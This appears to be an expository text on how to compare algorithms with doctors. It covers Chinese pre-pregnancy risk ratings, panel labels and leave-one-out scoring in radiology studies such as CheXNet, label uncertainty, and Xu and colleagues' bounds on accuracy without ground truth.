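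### Did the doctors change their cutoffs from couple to couple?

To look for such cutoffs, Feng and colleagues checked whether q, here the predicted chance of a risky rating, always rises with p, the predicted risk of an adverse outcome. They fitted a fifth-degree polynomial relating p and q for two doctors, one above the outcome-trained network's ROC curve who had seen 1,307 couples, and one below it who had seen 2,254. The fitted curve did not rise throughout for either doctor, or for all doctors together. Feng and colleagues concluded that the cutoffs depended on the couples' features, but as in the example with three doctors, the doctors could also have misjudged the risks.

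The fitted curves may also be unreliable, because a fifth-degree polynomial bends easily and the paper gives no margin of error for the bends. Feng and colleagues take the very different shapes of the two doctors' curves as a sign that the doctors had different incentives. But q seems to come from a single network fitted to all the doctors' ratings. If so, the shapes differ because the two doctors saw different couples, and they are weak evidence about either doctor's own cutoffs.

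Feng and colleagues then looked at one feature, a previous bad pregnancy outcome. They removed all doctors whose points were below the outcome-trained network's curve. The remaining doctors had seen 3,597 couples without a bad history and 490 with one, together about 2% of the sample. Within each group, these doctors' point was on the ROC curve or slightly above it. When the two groups were combined, the point fell below the curve. Feng and colleagues took this as evidence that the doctors' cutoffs depended on pregnancy history, and that this can make doctors who are better than the algorithm look worse.

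Removing the weaker doctors first makes this result much less convincing. Suppose that each doctor sees 100 couples, two of whom have an adverse outcome, and labels 20% of the couples as risky at random. A doctor misses both adverse outcomes with probability 0.8² = 0.64, and the filter removes her. Otherwise she catches one or both, which gives her a measured TPR of 0.5 or 1 at an FPR of about 0.2. A curve with an AUC of 0.677 typically has a TPR of roughly 0.4 at that FPR, so she stays. The remaining doctors, who were all guessing, have a pooled TPR of 0.2 / 0.36 = 0.56, well above the curve.

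The numbers in this example are close to the real ones. The average doctor in Henan saw 126 couples, fewer than three of whom had an adverse outcome. At the province's average rate, the 4,087 couples left after the filter would include only about 90 adverse outcomes, perhaps a dozen or two of them among couples with a bad history. If Feng and colleagues trained new models on these small groups, the models probably had low ROC curves, which would also make the doctors look better by comparison.

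Luck is a less satisfactory explanation for the drop when the groups were combined, because the same lucky doctors appear in both analyses. But the drop could occur even if doctors used no special cutoffs. A bad history probably raises the risk, so a model for all couples would gain accuracy by ranking couples with such a history above the rest. Doctors who underestimated the importance of the history would then fall behind the model, as would doctors who understood it but chose not to alarm the couple. A better test would have selected the doctors based on some of their couples and measured their performance on others.

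### The nationwide study

The same four researchers did separate the two steps in *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (*Management Science*, 2025). They started with 3.3 million couples from all 31 provinces who had a recorded pregnancy outcome in 2014 or 2015. Removing duplicates and couples with no diagnosis or more than half of the features missing left 1,137,010 couples, 28,716 doctors and 168 features. Of these couples, 5.38% had an abnormal birth outcome, more than twice the share in Henan. Differences in what counted as abnormal, or in how completely staff recorded it, may explain some of the gap.

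Pooled over all the couples, the doctors' FPR was 0.238 and their TPR was 0.284. Among couples the doctors rated risky, 6.4% had an abnormal outcome, compared with 5.1% of those they rated normal.

Judging doctors individually requires many patients per doctor, so the study kept the 584 doctors with more than 300 couples each. These doctors were 2% of the total but saw 51% of the couples. Their ratings were even less informative than those of doctors in general. When they rated a couple as risky because of the husband alone, 5.0% of the births were abnormal, compared with 5.1% for all their couples.

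The researchers divided these doctors' couples at random into three sets:

- 233,435 couples to train a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees.
- 175,226 couples to draw the algorithm's ROC curve. These and the training couples also served to decide which doctors to replace.
- 175,520 couples to test how well the remaining doctors and the algorithm did together. The algorithm's AUC here was 0.685.

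Each doctor has couples in all three sets. A doctor who looked bad in the first two through bad luck would therefore tend to look better in the third, which would shrink the measured gain from replacing her. This protects the final result from the problem with the Henan filter.

### Two rules for replacing a doctor

The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that each doctor estimates a couple's risk, correctly or not and perhaps with private information, and applies one cutoff to all her couples, though cutoffs may differ between doctors. The second is that the algorithm's curve is known exactly and the doctors' way of judging risk is fixed. The researchers defend the second assumption by noting that they had about 150,000 couples for the curve and a median of about 400 per doctor, and that doctors usually don't learn how earlier pregnancies ended before they see the next couple.

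The more cautious of the study's two rules, the confidence-region procedure from the previous section, replaced 175 of the 584 doctors, or 30.0%.

The second rule is Bayesian. It starts with a probability distribution for the doctor's true FPR and TPR and updates it with four counts from her record, such as the number of abnormal births she had rated risky. The starting distribution contains almost no information, so the result depends mostly on the counts. The researchers draw many pairs of FPR and TPR from the updated distribution and, for each point on the algorithm's curve, calculate the share of pairs that it beats on both rates. If the point with the highest share beats at least 95% of the pairs, the algorithm replaces the doctor and uses that point's cutoff for her couples. The highest share was 96.6% for one doctor shown in the paper, whom the algorithm replaced, and 31.8% for another.

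This rule replaced 269 doctors, or 46.1%. It is less strict than the cautious rule because it ignores the 5% of pairs that are hardest to beat. The cautious rule requires the classifier to beat a corner point that lies outside the confidence region.

Here is how the doctors and the algorithm did together on the test couples:

| Who decides | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| All 584 doctors | 0.2065 | 0.2264 |
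| Algorithm replaces 175 doctors, highest cutoffs | 0.1836 | 0.2974 |
| Algorithm replaces 175 doctors, lowest cutoffs | 0.2017 | 0.3326 |
| Algorithm replaces 269 doctors (Bayesian rule) | 0.1856 | 0.3319 |
| Algorithm decides a random 60% of cases | 0.1848 | 0.2893 |

The paper's main result is the fourth row, a 46.6% increase in the TPR and a 10.1% reduction in the FPR. Both percentages are relative to the first row, not to the 0.284 and 0.238 for doctors nationwide. Out of 10,000 couples, about 513 have an abnormal outcome. The doctors alone identify 116 of them and raise 1,959 false alarms. With the replacements, the number identified rises to 170 and false alarms fall to 1,761. That still leaves 343 abnormal births without a warning, and more than nine in ten warnings are still false.

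The last row shows whether it matters which doctors are replaced. The 269 doctors had handled 59.1% of the couples. Handing a random 60% of all decisions to the algorithm instead gives about the same FPR but a TPR more than four points lower, so the rule did find doctors whose decisions were worth replacing.

### How many doctors were really worse?

The 46.1% covers only the doctors with strong evidence against them, so the others are not necessarily as good as the algorithm. To check this, the researchers reversed the burden of proof. The algorithm replaced every doctor by default, and a doctor stayed only if her record showed with 95% probability that she was better. Six or seven doctors stayed, depending on how the researchers defined "better". The evidence was therefore strong against 269 doctors, strong in favour of about seven, and inconclusive for the remaining 300 or so.

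Chance alone could also explain the seven. If all 584 doctors had been exactly as good as the algorithm, a 95% criterion would still have picked out about 29 of them on average.

Whether the rule replaced a doctor depended heavily on how many couples the doctor had seen. In a regression, doctors who had seen more couples were significantly more likely to be replaced, although the number of couples had no detectable effect on a doctor's TPR at a given FPR. Experienced doctors were replaced more often because their longer records provided enough evidence that the algorithm outperformed them. The researchers acknowledge that their method therefore favours junior doctors, who are not replaced until they have seen enough patients.

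The same effect appears when the study is limited to the 367 doctors with at least 500 couples. The cautious rule replaces 36.8% of them (the 135 doctors mentioned at the beginning), and the Bayesian rule replaces 54.8%. The Bayesian rule's improvement is similar: it raises the TPR by 54.2% and lowers the FPR by 8.2%.

The researchers also tried several formulas for the loss from replacing a doctor, but none was clearly better than the basic rule. They trained a model to predict which couples a doctor would misjudge and let the algorithm take over only those cases, again without a clear gain. Whether doctors accepted the algorithm's decisions mattered more. If the 269 doctors accepted them in only 40% of cases, the TPR would be 0.268 instead of 0.332.

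### Township clinics and county hospitals

The study also reports that the algorithm replaced rural doctors more often, and suggests that it could help most in less developed regions. Its breakdown covers the 480 doctors whose workplace was known:

| Where the doctor practised | Doctors | Share replaced (Bayesian rule) |
|---|---|---|
| County hospital only | 161 | 39.8% |
| Township clinic only | 43 | 51.2% |
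| Both | 276 | 52.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a slightly wider gap, with 53.3% for rural clinics and 37.1% for urban ones. In either version, the township group has only 43 doctors, so the standard error of its share is almost eight percentage points, and chance could explain the difference between the township and county doctors. The difference between the county doctors and those who had worked in both places is less likely to be due to chance.

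Replacement also depends on the number of couples a doctor had seen. Township doctors had seen fewer than the other groups, which should have made them less likely to be replaced, so a regression of performance itself is more useful. At the same FPR, doctors who had worked only in county hospitals had a TPR about 0.018 higher than those who had worked in both settings, a difference that is just statistically significant. Doctors who had worked only in township clinics had a TPR about 0.025 lower than those who had worked in both, but this difference is not statistically significant. These results fit the view that better-trained doctors go to county hospitals, but the evidence is weak.

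### What the single cutoff assumes away

In the Henan study, Feng and colleagues argued that doctors' cutoffs depend on a couple's features, but their nationwide study, which used data from the same programme, assumes that they don't. The researchers say that without this assumption, any point below the curve could belong to a doctor who knows every risk exactly.

They give an extreme example of a doctor who understands the risks perfectly but does far worse than guessing. Couples' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The doctor's cutoff is 0 for the couples with the lowest risks, then climbs twice as fast as the risk until it reaches 1. She therefore rates as risky every couple whose risk is below one half and no others. Her TPR is 1/4 and her FPR is 3/4. (The paper prints 1/8 and 3/8, which are shares of all couples instead of shares of the abnormal and the normal births.)

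The researchers tested whether doctors' strictness was related to their patients' risk. They ranked the 584 doctors by FPR and found that those who gave more false alarms did not see riskier couples on average. This suggests that lenient and strict doctors had similar patients, but it doesn't address whether a single doctor treats her older couples differently from her younger ones. If every doctor in China were reluctant to warn older couples, and each saw the same mix of ages, the test would not detect it.

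Some of the study's conclusions hold without the assumption. The algorithm identified more abnormal births with fewer false alarms on couples it had not been trained on. These counts don't depend on why the doctors decided as they did. A health ministry that considers all missed abnormal births equally bad and all false alarms equally bad has a good reason to prefer the combined system.

The claim that 46.1% of the doctors process information less well than the algorithm is not justified. A doctor may be among the 269 because she misjudges risks, or because she judges them well but weighs the consequences differently for different couples. In the second case, replacing her could do harm. Part of the algorithm's higher TPR might come from warning older couples she had deliberately not warned because a false alarm could lead them to give up their last chance of a child. The table would count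 each correct warning as a gain and give every false warning the same weight.

One could look for such doctors by repeating the replacement test within groups of couples, for example by age or pregnancy history, but there is too little data per doctor. With 400 couples, a typical doctor in the study has about 20 abnormal births on record, so the standard error of her TPR is already more than nine points. Splitting those 20 births by age and history would leave most doctors in the inconclusive group. Pooling doctors would give larger samples, but pooling doctors who differ in strictness would bring back the averaging problem that the study set out to avoid.

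## Can the majority opinion of several doctors stand in for the truth?

China's pre-pregnancy programme could compare its doctors' ratings with the births that followed. A hospital that wants to test a program for reading X-rays rarely has such a record, but it can pay several radiologists to read the same films and treat their combined opinion, called a panel label, as correct. One doctor's opinion is an unreliable standard because doctors often disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite a concordance of about 75% among pathologists interpreting breast biopsies, which falls to 48% for borderline cases.

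### How several opinions become one label

*Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) describes three common procedures for turning several doctors' judgments into one label. In a majority vote, three or more doctors judge each case separately and the most common answer becomes the label. With an arbitrator, two doctors judge each case and a third, usually more senior, decides when they disagree. In a discussion, the doctors first judge separately and then talk through their disagreements until everyone accepts the same answer.

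Voting works well if the doctors' errors are independent. Suppose 100 of the clinic's 1,000 patients are ill and each doctor has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1. One doctor misdiagnoses 110 patients on average. Three doctors who vote miss an ill patient only if at least two of them do, which happens with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. They raise a false alarm with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The majority label is therefore wrong for about 36 patients with three doctors, and for about 13 with five.

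If the question has only two answers, an independent arbitrator produces the same labels as a three-way vote, because a third vote matters only when the first two differ. Two of the clinic's doctors disagree on about 194 of 1,000 patients, so the arbitrator reads only those cases instead of all 1,000.

A majority vote, like a model trained on many doctors' decisions, works only if most doctors are right about each kind of patient. If only 30% of doctors recognise a certain form of an illness, a majority of three doctors recognises it 22% of the time and a majority of five 16%, so adding doctors makes the label worse. A discussion might correct the label, since a doctor who has spotted the sign can point it out to the others. But it might fail if the others defer to whoever is most senior.

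### Scoring a doctor against her own panel

The comparison requires scores for both the doctors and the program, and often the only doctors who have read the cases are the panel's own members. Measuring them against their own panel's majority inflates their scores, because each member's vote counts toward that majority. If three doctors decide by tossing coins, each matches the majority in 75% of cases, because she is outvoted only when both of the others disagree with her. A fourth doctor who also tosses a coin but is not on the panel matches it in 50%.

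The advantage is smaller for competent doctors. In the clinic, a member of a three-doctor panel agrees with the panel's majority label on 90.3% of patients, while an equally skilled doctor from outside agrees with it on 86.4%. A program is always an outsider, so it has to be better than the panel's doctors to match their agreement rate.

The usual fix is leave-one-out scoring, in which researchers score each doctor against the majority of the other doctors. They then score the program against each of these reduced panels and average its results. Removing one doctor from a panel of three leaves two, who can tie, so four is a more practical minimum.

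The method also requires each doctor's separate answers, which public datasets do not always preserve. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) tried to compare AI models with individual dermatologists in this way. Three dermatologists had labelled 716 of the public cases, and all three considered the photographs good enough to grade in 318 cases. The researchers could reconstruct three separate sets of diagnoses for only 78 of these. The 78 were also harder than the 240 they had to drop, with more candidate diagnoses per case and lower confidence among the dermatologists.

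### CheXNet and the four radiologists

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) used leave-one-out scoring in *CheXNet*, one of the best-known comparisons of a program with doctors. They trained a neural network on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. Four Stanford radiologists, with 4 to 28 years of experience, then labelled 420 test X-rays. In the first version of the paper, the researchers scored each radiologist against the majority of the other three, and the network against each group of three in turn. The network's AUC was 0.788, and all four radiologists' points fell below its ROC curve.

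A revised version compared F1 scores instead. The F1 score of two readers is twice the number of films that both mark as pneumonia, divided by the number the first reader marks plus the number the second marks. It is 1 if they mark the same films and 0 if they have none in common. The researchers scored CheXNet against each of the four radiologists, and each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet. CheXNet's average F1 score was 0.435, and the radiologists' was 0.387.

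Each radiologist was scored against the other three and CheXNet. This counted her disagreements with the program against her, but it slightly raised the radiologists' average score. Let a be the average F1 score between two radiologists and b the average between a radiologist and CheXNet. The F1 score is the same whichever of the two readers supplies the answer key, so CheXNet's result is b = 0.435 and the radiologists' result is (3a + b) / 4 = 0.387. Solving for a gives about 0.37, so CheXNet agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with one another.

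A program can agree with doctors more often than they agree with each other without being better at finding pneumonia. Suppose several doctors follow the same rule but each departs from it at random in 20% of cases. Two of them agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, while a program that always applies the rule agrees with each of them in 80%, whether the rule is good or bad. The radiologists' low agreement with each other also makes their labels an unreliable standard for the comparison.

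Rajpurkar and colleagues list two limitations of their comparison. Neither the network nor the radiologists saw the patient's history or earlier films, and both saw only the frontal view, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a side view. They infer that the test underestimates radiologists. But the radiologists who provided the reference labels worked under the same limits, so a pneumonia visible only from the side would be scored as healthy for both the network and the radiologists being tested.

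Two days after the paper appeared, Stanford published a news release, Kubota's *Algorithm better at diagnosing pneumonia than radiologists* (2017). Critics objected to the word "diagnosing". According to the trade magazine Practical Patient Care, doctors diagnose pneumonia from a range of information that includes the X-ray. The paper had claimed only that the network detects pneumonia on X-rays.

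Others criticized the training labels, which a computer had extracted from radiologists' written reports. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, had a radiologist check about 700 images from this collection and another one. In the CheXNet collection, the share of positive labels that matched the image was mostly 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the documentation stated. These errors weaken the comparison with radiologists less than it may seem, because the 420 test films had new labels and a network can be more accurate than the noisy labels it was trained on. They matter more for CheXNet's results on 14 diseases, which were scored against the extracted labels.

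### Voting compared with discussion

Krause and colleagues at Google tested how much the choice of procedure matters for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina. Doctors grade it from photographs of the eye on a five-step scale from none to proliferative, the most severe form. Three retina specialists graded 1,958 photographs separately, then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

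Judged by that consensus, each specialist cleared 99% of the eyes without moderate or worse disease but found only 74% to 82% of the eyes with it. The majority vote of the same three specialists found 88.1%, and they identified the other 11.9% only in the discussion. These figures overstate the specialists' accuracy, because the specialists helped reach the consensus they were scored against.

Three ophthalmologists who had no part in the consensus also graded the photographs. When their majority vote differed from the consensus, the most common cause was a missed microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel), which accounted for 36% of cases. Another 20% were caused by artefacts that looked like disease, such as dust spots on the lens. The same spot can recur in many photographs and mislead several readers, so voting does little to correct these errors.

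The procedure also affected how much a program appeared to improve. Krause and colleagues fed their network images of increasing resolution and measured how well it detected mild or worse retinopathy. The AUC rose by only about 0.01 when measured against the specialists' majority vote, but from 0.952 to 0.984 when measured against the consensus. For moderate or worse disease, the improvement over an earlier network was also larger when measured against the consensus than against the majority vote.

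A plausible reason is that the voters missed some tiny lesions that a network can detect only in sharper images. A microaneurysm may take up one pixel or less in an image 299 pixels wide, but it takes up about seven at the network's final resolution of 779 pixels. Finding a lesion that the voters missed does not raise the network's measured accuracy, and it may count as a false alarm. A developer with only majority labels might have concluded that sharper images were not worth the extra computing.

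The final network agreed with the consensus about as well as individual ophthalmologists did. Its weighted kappa was 0.84, and theirs ranged from 0.80 to 0.84. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and it gives partial credit for near misses. The study had no independent test of whether the consensus was closer to the truth than the majority vote. The specialists settled on sharper definitions of the grades as they talked, and afterwards said they had been more precise than doctors usually are in practice, so part of what the consensus added may be this group's own convention.

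Such choices can also change which program wins. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) cites earlier work in which rankings in image-analysis competitions changed depending on which annotators were used and how the organisers combined their labels.

### Cases on which the panel splits

A majority label looks the same whether the vote was five to zero or three to two. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate how this affects accuracy scores. Let p be the share of the panel that voted for the majority label, so a three-to-two vote gives p = 0.6. They assume that another doctor with similar training would choose that label with probability p. On N cases with the same p, that doctor's expected accuracy against the majority label is then p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / N).

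With 100 cases at p = 0.6, an expert has a 98% chance of scoring at least 50% but only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of reaching 80%. At p = 0.9, her chance of reaching 80% is 99%. Coin tosses would average 50% on both sets. On closely split cases, an expert therefore scores only slightly better than a coin toss, and a poor program can score close to both.

The F1 score also depends on m, the share of cases that the panel calls positive. The doctor is expected to get mNp true positives, (1 − m)N(1 − p) false positives and mN(1 − p) false negatives, which gives

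expected F1 = 2mp / (2mp + 1 − p).

If a doctor has a 90% chance of agreeing with the panel on each case, her expected F1 against the panel's majority opinion is 0.90 when the panel calls half the cases positive, but only 0.15 when it calls 1% positive.

Elangovan and colleagues compared these predictions with readings of 500 chest X-rays from Stanford. Five radiologists supplied the panel label, and three others read the same films, so none of the three had a vote in the label. On films that split the panel three to two, the three radiologists' average accuracy was 0.63, close to the predicted 0.6. On unanimous films it was 0.95. The researchers then asked four general-purpose AI models about the same films. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the results for Google's Gemini 3 were as follows:

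| Panel vote | Films | Of these positive | F1, radiologists | F1, Gemini 3 | Accuracy, radiologists | Accuracy, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 142 | 72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 4 to 1 | 196 | 73 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 5 to 0 | 162 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| All | 500 | 151 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The radiologists' F1 score is only 0.02 higher than Gemini's over all the films, but 0.35 higher on the films where all five panel members agreed. Elangovan and colleagues conclude that the overall difference understates how much weaker the model is, and recommend that studies report results separately for each level of agreement.

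The 0.35 is less impressive than it looks, because only six of the 162 unanimous films are positive. Gemini found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms among the other 156. Finding one more would have raised its F1 score by about 0.07. F1 doesn't count the films that both reader and panel call healthy, so 13 false alarms lower the score a lot when there are only six positives. The gap in accuracy is 0.07 on both the unanimous and the four-to-one films, and 0.06 overall.

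Other findings in the study support the argument better. The panel was unanimous about the presence or absence of medical devices such as tubes on 345 films, about 158 of them positive. On these films, the radiologists' accuracy was 0.98 and Gemini's was 0.72. On the 50 films that split the panel three to two, the radiologists' accuracy was 0.67 and Gemini's was 0.62. For lung opacity, though, the F1 gap was almost the same on split films (0.06) as on unanimous ones (0.07). Gemini 2.5 appeared to be better than Gemini 3 on split films but worse on unanimous ones.

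Elangovan and colleagues also reanalysed about 200,000 mammography screenings, each read by two doctors, with a third label to settle disagreements. No other doctor had read the images, so the researchers simulated one by drawing at random from the labels that define the truth. Where the two readers agreed, the simulated doctor has an accuracy of 1.00 because all the labels are the same. Where they disagreed, its accuracy is 0.67 because two of the three labels match the majority. The accuracy gap between the simulated doctor and the AI program was 0.42 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, but the method fixes the simulated doctor's accuracy in both. This is the most extreme form of the problem of scoring a doctor against her own panel, and the result provides no independent support for the theory.

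Sorting cases by agreement also favours the doctors, because a film on which five radiologists agree is easy for radiologists but not necessarily for a program. A program might perform best on the films that divide radiologists, perhaps because it can measure a heart's width exactly, but the panel's label is too unstable on those films to show this.

### What lies behind a disagreement

How to treat split votes depends on why the doctors disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgments from HealthBench, a benchmark of chatbots' answers to health questions. In each judgment, one of 186 physicians decided whether an answer met a certain criterion. The physicians who judged the same answer disagreed in 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

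Stricter physicians, like the Chinese doctors who rated almost everybody as high risk, explain little of the disagreement here. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the judgments, differences between criteria for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% was specific to the case. Ignoring the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

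Some of that remainder must be chance, which more votes would cancel out. But at least half of the cases had only two physicians, and two votes cannot settle a disagreement. Some of it also comes from missing information. When the question to the chatbot lacked context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as for questions without uncertainty. Extra voters don't supply the missing context, so writing a fuller question is the better remedy. The effect is small, though, and explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

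Physicians were no more likely to disagree when medicine has no settled answer to the question (odds ratio 1.01). They were judging a chatbot's answer, not the medical question, so they could agree, for example, that an answer was suitably cautious. Still, Elangovan and colleagues treat agreement as a measure of certainty, and this result is a reason to be wary of doing so.

### Labels that keep the disagreement

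A study can keep the minority's votes in the label. Dermatologists often give a short ranked list of possible conditions for a patient. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) converts several such lists into a "plausibility" for each condition, which is how likely that condition is to be the true one given the lists.

Suppose the dermatologists' lists for a rash give eczema a plausibility of 0.6, psoriasis 0.3 and a fungal infection 0.1. A program that answers "eczema" for 100 such patients scores 100% if eczema is treated as the only correct label, but 60% if each answer is scored by its plausibility. Elangovan and colleagues cite Stutz and colleagues (2025), who found in dermatology that ignoring this uncertainty overestimates a model's performance.

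Scoring against a single label also rewards overconfidence. If the label is eczema, a program that gives eczema a probability of 100% will look better than one that gives it 60%, although the second describes the evidence more accurately. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* argues against forcing a single label for this reason and notes that measures such as AUC have versions that accept probabilities as labels.

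Plausibilities still come from doctors' opinions. If every dermatologist diagnoses only eczema and the patient has something else, the true condition gets a plausibility of zero.

### When a panel replaced the labels on file

An experiment with knee X-rays shows how much a conclusion can depend on who supplied the labels. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 X-rays, once with the help of an AI program and once without, 28 days apart. The program was deliberately mediocre and agreed with the labels in the public image collection on 70% of the X-rays. Measured against those labels, it raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, a statistically significant gain.

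The researchers then had a radiologist and two radiology residents grade the films without seeing the old labels. After discussing their disagreements, the three placed 23 of the 50 films in grade 1, the doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with the program's help, but the increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

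Using the panel changed the labels and also removed the doubtful films, so the result does not by itself show that the old labels were wrong or that the benefit was false. The next table separates these two effects. An odds ratio above 1 means that the students did better with the program.

| Answer key | Films | Odds ratio for a correct answer with AI help | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old labels | All 50 | 1.23 | Yes |
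| Panel | 27 clear films | 1.16 | No |
| Old labels | Same 27 films | 1.14 | No |
| Old labels | 23 doubtful films | 1.37 | Yes |
| Panel, doubtful films counted as healthy | All 50 | 1.02 | No |
| Panel, doubtful films counted as arthritis | All 50 | 1.11 | No |

The old and new labels give almost the same result on the 27 clear films, so the benefit shrank there because the doubtful films were gone. On the doubtful films, the program had steered students towards the old labels, on which it had been trained. This helped the students only if those labels were right. The last two rows keep all 50 films and change only the answer key, and the benefit is small in both.

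The panel was not a reliable standard either. Before their discussion, the three readers agreed on the five-grade scale only a little more than chance would predict (kappa 0.181). They also graded more severely on average than the doctors who gave the old labels, and some films with identical sets of initial grades received different final grades. Baltay and colleagues therefore claim only that two sets of expert opinions led to different conclusions about the same students, not that the panel corrected the old labels.

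### Mistakes that every reader makes

Adding more doctors can't correct an error that every doctor makes. Suppose that half of each clinic doctor's errors are shared. Ten of the 100 ill patients have an illness that leaves no trace on the image, so every doctor misses them, and 45 of the 900 healthy patients have a harmless feature that every doctor mistakes for the illness. The doctors' remaining errors are independent, and each doctor still has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1.

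| Doctors voting | Missed, all errors independent | False alarms, all errors independent | Missed, half of errors shared | False alarms, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90 | 20 | 90 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 13 | 52 |
| 5 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 46 |
| Very many | 0 | 0 | 10 | 45 |

When the doctors share errors, a panel of five already removes almost all the errors that voting can remove, and adding a hundred more doctors would still leave 55 patients misdiagnosed. If programs are scored against the panel's majority opinion, one that perfectly imitates the panel would get 100%, while one that diagnoses every patient correctly would get 94.5%. Scoring against a single doctor's diagnoses would also favor a perfect imitation over a flawless program.

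Doctors reading the same images often make the same errors because they all lack the same information. Krause and colleagues used yellowish deposits on the retina as a sign of macular edema, a swelling at its centre, but a proper diagnosis generally requires stereoscopic photographs or a scan that shows depth. Their photographs did not show the swelling itself, so adding more specialists would not have made it visible.

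The same limit applies when a program does the voting. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) rechecked the answers in MedCalc-Bench, a test of whether AI models can calculate medical risk scores from patient notes. An older language model had helped produce those answers. The researchers ran a newer one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, five times on each question and accepted an answer if at least four runs agreed. Recent models' measured accuracy was 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the new answers than against the old ones.

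For 50 questions chosen from those where old and new answers differed most, a physician worked out the score independently. The new answers were clearly better, matching the physician's 74% of the time compared with 20% for the old ones, but they still differed from the physician's in about a quarter of these hard cases. Five runs of one model can cancel its random errors, but if the model misreads a scoring rule, it will probably do so in every run.

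Shared errors are a particular problem for the advice to rely on unanimous cases. If the clinic doctors' errors were all independent, five doctors would unanimously misdiagnose about one patient in 24,000. With half of the errors shared, they unanimously misdiagnose 55 in every 1,000. A program that diagnosed those 55 patients correctly would be marked wrong on all of them, and they are among the cases where the majority opinion looks most reliable.

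## Can accuracy be estimated when no case has a known true answer?

A panel label treats the doctors' combined opinion as the truth. Other methods treat the true answer as unknown and estimate how often each doctor or program is right from the pattern of agreement among several opinions. These methods need more than one opinion per patient, because a single diagnosis per patient cannot show whether the model or the doctors are more accurate. They also need an assumption about how errors are related, because doctors who all make the same mistakes agree as often as doctors who all give the correct answer.

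### A ceiling for the doctors and a floor for the model

Xu and colleagues compare an upper bound on the doctors' average accuracy with a lower bound on the model's accuracy. A researcher can compute both without any true answers. If the model's lower bound is higher than the doctors' upper bound, the model is more accurate than the average doctor.

To derive the ceiling, take two doctors with accuracies a₁ and a₂. They agree whenever both are right, and perhaps also on some patients about whom both are wrong, so their agreement rate is at least the chance that both are right. Now assume that when one doctor is right about a patient, the other is at least as likely as usual to be right. The chance that both are right is then at least a₁ × a₂, and

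agreement of the two doctors ≥ a₁ × a₂.

Averaging this over all pairs of K doctors, and counting each doctor as also paired with herself, turns the right-hand side into the square of the average accuracy. The ceiling is therefore

U = √(average agreement over all K × K pairs).

For the floor, let G be the doctors' majority label. The model matches G when both are right or when both give the same wrong answer. The model's accuracy also has two parts, the cases in which both are right and the cases in which the model is right and G is wrong. Assume that when G is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to repeat G's wrong answer. Its accuracy is then at least

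L = share of cases on which the model matches G.

Most benchmarks already report L and call it accuracy.

Suppose five doctors at the clinic each have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 and err independently. Any two of them agree on 80.6% of patients. Of the 25 pairs, five are a doctor paired with herself, so the average agreement is (5 + 20 × 0.806) / 25 = 0.845. The ceiling is therefore 0.919, and the doctors' true accuracy is 0.89. A model that matches the majority label on 940 of the 1,000 patients has a floor of 0.94, which is above the ceiling.

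The self-pairs raise the ceiling, especially for small panels. Xu and colleagues also use a version without them, which gives √0.806 = 0.898 here. This version is strictly a ceiling only if all the doctors are equally accurate, but the error is tiny when their accuracy differs moderately.

Errors that the doctors share raise the ceiling. If the five doctors made exactly the same mistakes, they would always agree, the ceiling would be 1, and no model could pass the test. Shared errors therefore make the test less likely to conclude wrongly that the model is better.

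### The results on language tasks

Xu and colleagues applied their bounds to published results on three language tasks. In the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two tasks use the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and involve judging how positive a sentence is, with two possible answers in one task and five in the other.

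| | SNLI | SST, two answers | SST, five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test examples | 10,000 | 1,821 | 2,210 |
| Annotators per example | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Human ceiling | 0.904 | 0.960 | 0.790 |
| Human ceiling without self-pairs | 0.879 | 0.939 | 0.660 |
| Floor of the best model listed | 0.919 | 0.971 | 0.591 |
| Confidence that the model is better | 0.9999 | 0.62 | none |

The confidence accounts for the limited number of test examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an agreement rate measured on N examples is off by more than t in a given direction is at most exp(−2Nt²). Xu and colleagues split the gap between the floor and the ceiling into two margins of error, one for each, and subtract the two error probabilities from 1 to get the confidence.

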